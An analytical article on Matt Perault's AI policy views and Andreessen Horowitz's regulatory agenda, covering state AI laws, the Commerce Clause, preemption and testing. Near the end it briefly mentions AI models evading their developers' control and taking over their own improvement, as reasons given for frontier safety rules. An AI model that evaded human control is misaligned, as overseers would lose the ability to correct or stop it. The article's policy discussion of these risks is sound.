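Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill in 2023 to explicitly exclude generative AI from Section 230. Fortune reported that Senator Ted Cruz blocked it. Perault's forecast that courts would lead has therefore held up well.

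Perault's forecast about the drawbacks of liability has been less accurate. The largest companies did not retreat, and OpenAI began rolling out autonomous agents in ChatGPT in the same month that the eight states sued it. At least one product does clearly differ by state. xAI changed its chatbot Grok in Minnesota after the state banned AI tools that create fake nude images of people (Ticong, 2026, *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*). A federal judge left the ban in force in September while xAI challenges it (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*). But that change followed a law against one specific harm and was what legislators wanted, whereas Perault had feared a patchwork caused by lawsuits of every kind. The effect on startups is harder to judge, because nobody can count the companies that were never started for fear of lawsuits.

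### Big Tech's investments in AI startups

By August 2024 antitrust agencies in the United States, Britain and the European Union had examined Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, and the American and British agencies were also looking at Google's and Amazon's investments in Anthropic. The agencies worried about acting too late, as they arguably had in search and social media. Perault argued in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition, that the investments showed little sign of harming competition and had probably increased it.

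Perault pointed first to how quickly the companies reacted to one another. Anthropic released Claude a few months after ChatGPT appeared, and Google and Meta hurried to release their own models. When Microsoft put AI into its Bing search engine, Google rushed to do the same. The judge who had just found Google to be a search monopolist called this "a clear example of Google responding to competition".

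Users could also switch chatbots easily because they left little behind, and many put the same question to several. Meta was giving away its Llama models, which lowered costs for developers who could not afford to train their own. The investments had funded OpenAI's early lead and then Anthropic, a strong rival that did not depend on Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI was even planning a search product that would compete with that of its investor, Microsoft.

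Perault was more cautious here than he had been in 2019, when he told Congress that barriers to entry were low. He now acknowledged that computing power and talent were expensive and that network effects might have made it harder to leave some earlier products. His point about switching was sound for the chatbots of 2024, but it weakens as assistants store more about their users and connect to their files and accounts.

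People who worry about the deals can accept nearly all of this evidence. A startup may compete hard and still depend on a larger company for the computing power it will need later. If the larger company also owns part of the startup and sells a competing model, it has reasons to learn the startup's plans and to keep the startup from buying cloud services elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic got money and computing power, but that doesn't show that the next startup can get them.

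The FTC's staff set out these concerns in January 2025, after studying the three partnerships. They found that the deals gave the investors equity, a share of revenue, and some consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The AI companies had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could restrict other companies' access to computing power and engineers, make it harder for the AI companies to switch clouds, and give the investors sensitive information that their rivals lacked. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

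The FTC study's findings only partly contradict Perault. They undercut his description of the investments as mainly helping new competitors. But he had also urged enforcers to keep watching for exclusivity and for restrictions on cloud services and chips, and he wanted agencies to learn about the market before suing anyone, as the FTC did through its study.

He was less convincing on hiring. Microsoft had hired leading staff from the startup Inflection, Amazon the founders of Adept, and Google the founders of Character.AI. Perault argued that these hires strengthened the three large companies' AI teams and so increased competition among them. He gave much less weight to what happened to the startups, although he suggested that enforcers study the long-term effects.

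He thought lawmakers posed the larger threat to competition. He listed proposals for risk assessments, safety disclosures, licenses and labels on AI content, along with a new Colorado law requiring developers of "high risk" AI to use reasonable care. He argued that a company with thousands of lawyers could absorb the compliance costs, while a startup would have to pay them with money meant for product development. He quoted David Dayen, a journalist and critic of monopolies, who thought existing laws on consumer protection, civil rights and antitrust covered harmful uses of AI. The idea that compliance costs protect large companies is also central to Andreessen Horowitz's agenda for "Little Tech", the firm's name for startups.

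Perault's idea that AI laws endanger competition more than the investments do is plausible, but he supported it with much less evidence than he gave about the investments. He cited no startup that had closed or changed its plans because of an AI rule, and no estimate of compliance costs. He admitted that safety rules might be worth some loss of competition, but replied that nobody knew enough about their costs and benefits. That uncertainty is a reason to study proposed laws better, but it does not show that they are the bigger danger.

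The article disclosed that Perault's consulting clients included technology companies and linked to a list of his center's funders without naming any. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose investments he was defending, had all been funders when the center opened.

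## Head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz

Perault had joined Andreessen Horowitz by mid-November 2024. The firm made him head of AI policy in its Washington office to lead bipartisan work on open-source models and AI startups, according to ChainCatcher's *a16z appoints former Facebook policy director Matt Perault* (2024), based on a report by The Information. He oversees the firm's AI policy strategy and helps the companies it invests in deal with AI laws, according to his biography on the a16z website.

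The firm had set much of its policy program before Perault joined. Four months earlier, its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, had declared bad government policy the biggest threat to startups. In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), they argued that dominant companies lobby for rules that startups cannot cope with, a process known as regulatory capture. They promised to back politicians who supported Little Tech and oppose those who didn't, whatever their party. Perault already held a similar view, having warned in 2023 and 2024 that compliance costs would favor large companies.

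The firm had also decided to favor regulating AI's use rather than its development before Perault arrived. He said so in a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, an April 2026 conversation with Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs. He called the principle the cornerstone of their approach and said he wished he could take credit for it. His own contributions, several written with Jai Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal and policy officer, mostly concern which government should regulate AI and what evidence it should have.

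### Regulating use, not development

Under this principle, the law should punish harmful uses of AI rather than regulate how models are built. Suppose a scammer clones a man's voice with an AI tool, phones his grandmother and persuades her to wire $5,000 for bail. A prosecutor can charge the scammer with fraud, just as if he had done the impression himself. If the fraud statute has a loophole for AI, legislators would close it rather than make the tool's developer write an impact assessment, a formal study of the harms a product might cause. Perault said in April that an assessment might prevent fraud in some circumstances, but he thought the chances "pretty small". He thinks the threat of prosecution is more likely to prevent it.

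That threat does little against a scammer who works from abroad under a false name. The developer is much easier to find, and could check that people have agreed to have their voices cloned. A rule requiring this check might protect the grandmother better than a harsher penalty for fraud.

The firm's program is less strict than the slogan. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, a nine-point plan from December 2025, would leave negligence suits in place and have judges consider whether a company took good-faith precautions. It would also require providers, whether or not anyone had been harmed, to offer parents controls over teenagers' use, tell minors that they are talking to an AI, and have a procedure for users who mention suicide.

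Perault also wants penalties to be the same whether or not someone used AI. He criticized a Tennessee bill whose first draft, by his account, would have punished using AI to do work that requires a license, such as law or medicine, as severely as murder. He opposes barring everyone under 18 from AI tools because he thinks a ban makes sense only when the overwhelming majority of uses are harmful.

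### What Congress and the states should each do

In *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, Perault (2025) proposed that Congress regulate the design, construction and performance of AI models, along with liability for content and intellectual property, while states enforce their own criminal, civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust laws. He wrote in February 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed American politicians with a strong new model, and argued that differing state rules would slow American developers, especially startups.

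In a16z's *Who Regulates AI?*, Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, drew an analogy to cars for Perault and Ramaswamy, saying that a state may set speed limits and license drivers but should not redesign the engine of every car in the country. Ramaswamy added that training takes months and costs so much that no company could realistically train a separate model for each state. One state's training rule would therefore bind everyone. This is a good argument against state training rules but a weaker one against disclosure rules, because a company can publish one safety document for the whole country.

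Perault bases his constitutional argument on the Dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have inferred that states may not interfere too much with that commerce even when Congress has passed no law. A state may not favor its own businesses over outsiders. Its power to control business that takes place wholly in other states is also limited, though judges disagree about how much. Nor may it burden interstate commerce in a way that is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits, a test called Pike balancing after a 1970 Supreme Court case. Few AI laws openly favor local companies, so Perault relies mainly on Pike balancing and treats a law's effects in other states as part of its burden on interstate commerce.

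### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill required developers to adopt a safety protocol, describe how they tested a model's potential for harm, and put safeguards in place against an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". It covered models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York.

In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued against the bill in September, before the governor had decided on it. Their main example was open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. If a company in Seattle releases one and a New York business builds a product on it, the Seattle company could be liable under New York law without having dealt with anyone there. It could forbid the use of its model in New York, but users could easily get around the ban.

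The difficulty of leaving New York matters because of a 2023 Supreme Court decision that upheld California's ban on the sale of pork from cruelly confined animals. The Court emphasized that farmers could change all their farms, keep the pork meant for California separate, or stop selling there. The best part of Perault and Ramaswamy's argument is that an open-source developer cannot reliably do either of the last two.

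Three appellate lawyers gave Perault a more mixed view in a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*. Paul Mezzina said that after the pork case a state law is not invalid just because it has practical effects elsewhere. Allon Kedem pointed out that courts may read a broadly worded law as covering only what happens inside the state. William Jay thought disclosure requirements might not weigh heavily in a balancing test, but he was more troubled by provisions that stop a company from releasing a model anywhere until it has filed paperwork in one state.

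Perault and Ramaswamy also exaggerated the bill's effect on startups. They described companies without a general counsel and wrote that every open-source developer would have to comply with the state proposals. But the RAISE Act covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, the most capable kind, so most startups would have had no obligations under it. A few heavily funded startups do spend that much, and smaller ones could suffer if a large company stopped releasing open models.

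They did offer better evidence on compliance costs than Perault had in 2024. They cited a study in which small companies' profits fell by 12 percent after Europe's privacy law took effect, compared with less than 5 percent for large companies. But the European law applies to businesses of nearly every size, so the study is weak evidence about the effects of a law that exempts small ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes. The final version requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

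Perault still opposed this kind of law with the higher threshold. In April 2026 McCune told him that Democrats in Congress wanted a federal safety framework like California's SB 53, whose main duties also apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Perault said the firm would "strongly oppose" such a framework because it would make it hard for Little Tech to compete. He did not explain how a rule for companies of that size would make it harder for smaller ones to compete.

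### Evidence for judges

In April 2026, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law, partly under the Dormant Commerce Clause. In *The Evidence Gap*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argued that judges in such cases have to compare costs and benefits with almost no data. Even with good data, judges would not know what ratio of costs to benefits is too high. A law that costs $2 for every $1 of benefit might survive, but nobody knows whether a cost of $3 or $4 would be "clearly excessive".

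Ramaswamy and Perault propose that every state AI bill come with a statement estimating the bill's costs and benefits and explaining why legislators rejected less burdensome options. A government office would check these estimates every six to twelve months after the law passed. Companies could report their compliance costs anonymously to the Commerce Department. State attorneys general would publish the benefits of their own AI laws and the costs that other states' laws imposed on their residents. Perault had promoted sandboxes and policy experiments at UNC. The article recommends them too, and adds that they should produce reports that courts could use.

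Better evidence could help uphold a good law as well as strike down a bad one, as the article acknowledges, but the sources of that evidence may not be impartial. Companies that want a law struck down have the strongest reason to report high costs, and anonymity would make their figures hard to check. The federal agencies that would analyze state laws answer to a president who had ordered the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones and the Justice Department to challenge them in court. Perault told McCune that the proposal felt "totally non-controversial" to him and that some of the criticism from people in law and AI did not make sense. Distrust of these sources may explain some of that criticism.

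### Federal preemption

The constitutional argument would let courts strike down state laws one at a time, but a federal law could preempt, or override, many state laws on the same matter at once. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years, later reduced to five. Farlow recounts in *Hal 9000 "among the Several States"* that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

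Perault had written favorably in February 2025 about a temporary moratorium as a way to gather data before states acted, and he later confirmed that the firm supported the one in Congress. But he would let states do more than it allowed. The moratorium exempted general laws that also covered AI, such as an ordinary fraud statute, while Perault also has no objection to a state fraud law written specifically for AI. In April 2026 he admitted that public opinion had moved against the firm on preemption, and blamed this partly on the word "moratorium" and on skepticism about AI.

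By then the White House had issued its own proposal, a framework released on March 20. It created no legal duties but urged Congress to replace the patchwork of state laws with federal rules, according to Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026). Congress would override state AI laws that imposed undue burdens, while states would keep their traditional police powers and control of zoning. Perault liked that the framework paid attention to fraud and contained few proposals about AI development.

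Critics of preemption worry about what would replace the state laws. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) reports that after the moratorium failed, a consensus formed that Congress should not override state AI laws without a national framework. Perault also wants Congress to legislate, but to require very little of developers. If Congress overrode the New York and California laws on his terms, the largest developers would no longer have to publish safety frameworks and would have no comparable federal duty.

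Perault would answer that laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection would still apply. He also suggested giving enforcement agencies more money, partly to attract Democratic votes. Those laws cover many harms, but they do not generally require a developer to look for dangerous capabilities before releasing a model.

Some supporters of federal safety rules have also objected to giving up state laws to get them. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the proposed Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet for the safety of frontier AI, but judged that the bill would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws.

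### Disclosure, testing and the calls to slow down

The firm does accept one national disclosure rule, which its roadmap compares to a nutrition label. The developer of a base model would disclose who built it, its release date, the period its training data covers, its intended use, the kinds of input and output it handles, the languages it supports and its terms of use. Less powerful models would be exempt, though the roadmap gives no cutoff. The label would help customers choose a model but would not include safety test results.

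In April, Perault discussed testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that evaluates AI models. He was open to a system of many affordable benchmarks whose results customers could compare. But he said he would consider it licensing if the government required a certain score on a single government benchmark, because a developer would need permission to release a model. He expected a few large companies to shape the test in their own favor.

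| Proposed duty | Position | Who stated it |
|---|---|---|
| Label with basic facts about a model | Accept, except for less powerful models | The firm, December 2025 |
| Tests against a choice of benchmarks | Possibly workable | Perault, April 2026 |
| Impact assessments and audits | Oppose, as a burden on startups with little benefit | Perault, April 2026 |
| Minimum test score before release | Oppose, as licensing | Perault, April 2026 |
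| Voluntary certification that earns protection from liability | Oppose if startups would find it harder to obtain | Perault, April 2026 |

Perault's objection to voluntary certification is surprising because his 2024 model bill offered AI companies relief from state enforcement if they applied and were accepted. A startup could have struggled with that application too.

The federal debate soon moved toward the rules Perault opposes. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit independent evaluators to their offices. The government could block risky training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. The wait is meant to prevent AI from fully taking over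 its own improvement. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses this danger under the heading of a speed limit. Perault commented on licensing seven months before Amodei's proposal, but a government power to block training would clearly count as licensing by his definition.

The case for such rules is that some dangers arise before anyone uses a model to cause harm. A model under test might evade its developer's control, or a thief might steal it. If it evades control, there may be no criminal to punish. Compensation would also be of little use after a large enough disaster. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, goes further than Amodei and wants to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China. He does not believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence,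 how to make superintelligent AI safe.

Perault and Ramaswamy's closest answer is that studying catastrophic risks could distract developers from routine safety problems that affect more people. That is a fair concern for a ten-person startup but not for the companies Amodei has in mind. Their other answer would be regulatory capture, which David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Amodei's plan of promoting, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Anthropic could afford to comply with rules that would burden a newcomer. But Lifland works for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that sells no models, and the danger could be real even if the accusation is true.

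The firm partly concedes the point in its roadmap, where it suggests that a government office test whether models can help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks or evade human control. It does not say that developers should have to hold back models that do badly on those tests. Holding back matters most for open models, since a developer cannot recall copies people have downloaded. On an a16z podcast in April, two officials of Black Forest Labs, which makes open image models, told Perault that open models lower developers' costs and reduce the world's dependence on a few closed services. They supported targeted rules and saw restrictions on access as a last resort.

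### The firm's money

Andreessen Horowitz profits when the companies it owns shares in avoid costly rules. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, reviewed 18 of its investments for the Midas Project, a watchdog group. They included a network of fake accounts that passed off AI-generated ads as posts by real people, and AI companion apps linked to suicide. Johnston also criticized the firm for spending tens of millions of dollars on AI policy and for helping launch Leading the Future, a $100 million super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections). According to Johnston, the firm also successfully pushed for the executive order against state AI laws.

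In its roadmap, the firm responds to the general charge that it puts profit before safety. Its funds last 10 to 20 years, so it says that insecure or misleading products would hurt its own investors. This is partly true, but a venture capital firm loses only its stake when a company fails and can earn many times that stake when one succeeds, so it has reason to accept more risk than the public would.

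Others doubt that the firm speaks for small companies. Mike Masnick wrote in the Techdirt article *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) that the founders' talk of Little Tech "always rang hollow". Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years, and the firm invested in xAI, the company that sued Colorado.

None of this refutes Perault's claim that state laws hurt startups, but it is a reason to ask for evidence outsiders can check. He told McCune that the firm had once warned a portfolio company about a state bill that would essentially have put it out of business, and that the company had not been following the bill. He did not name the company or the bill.
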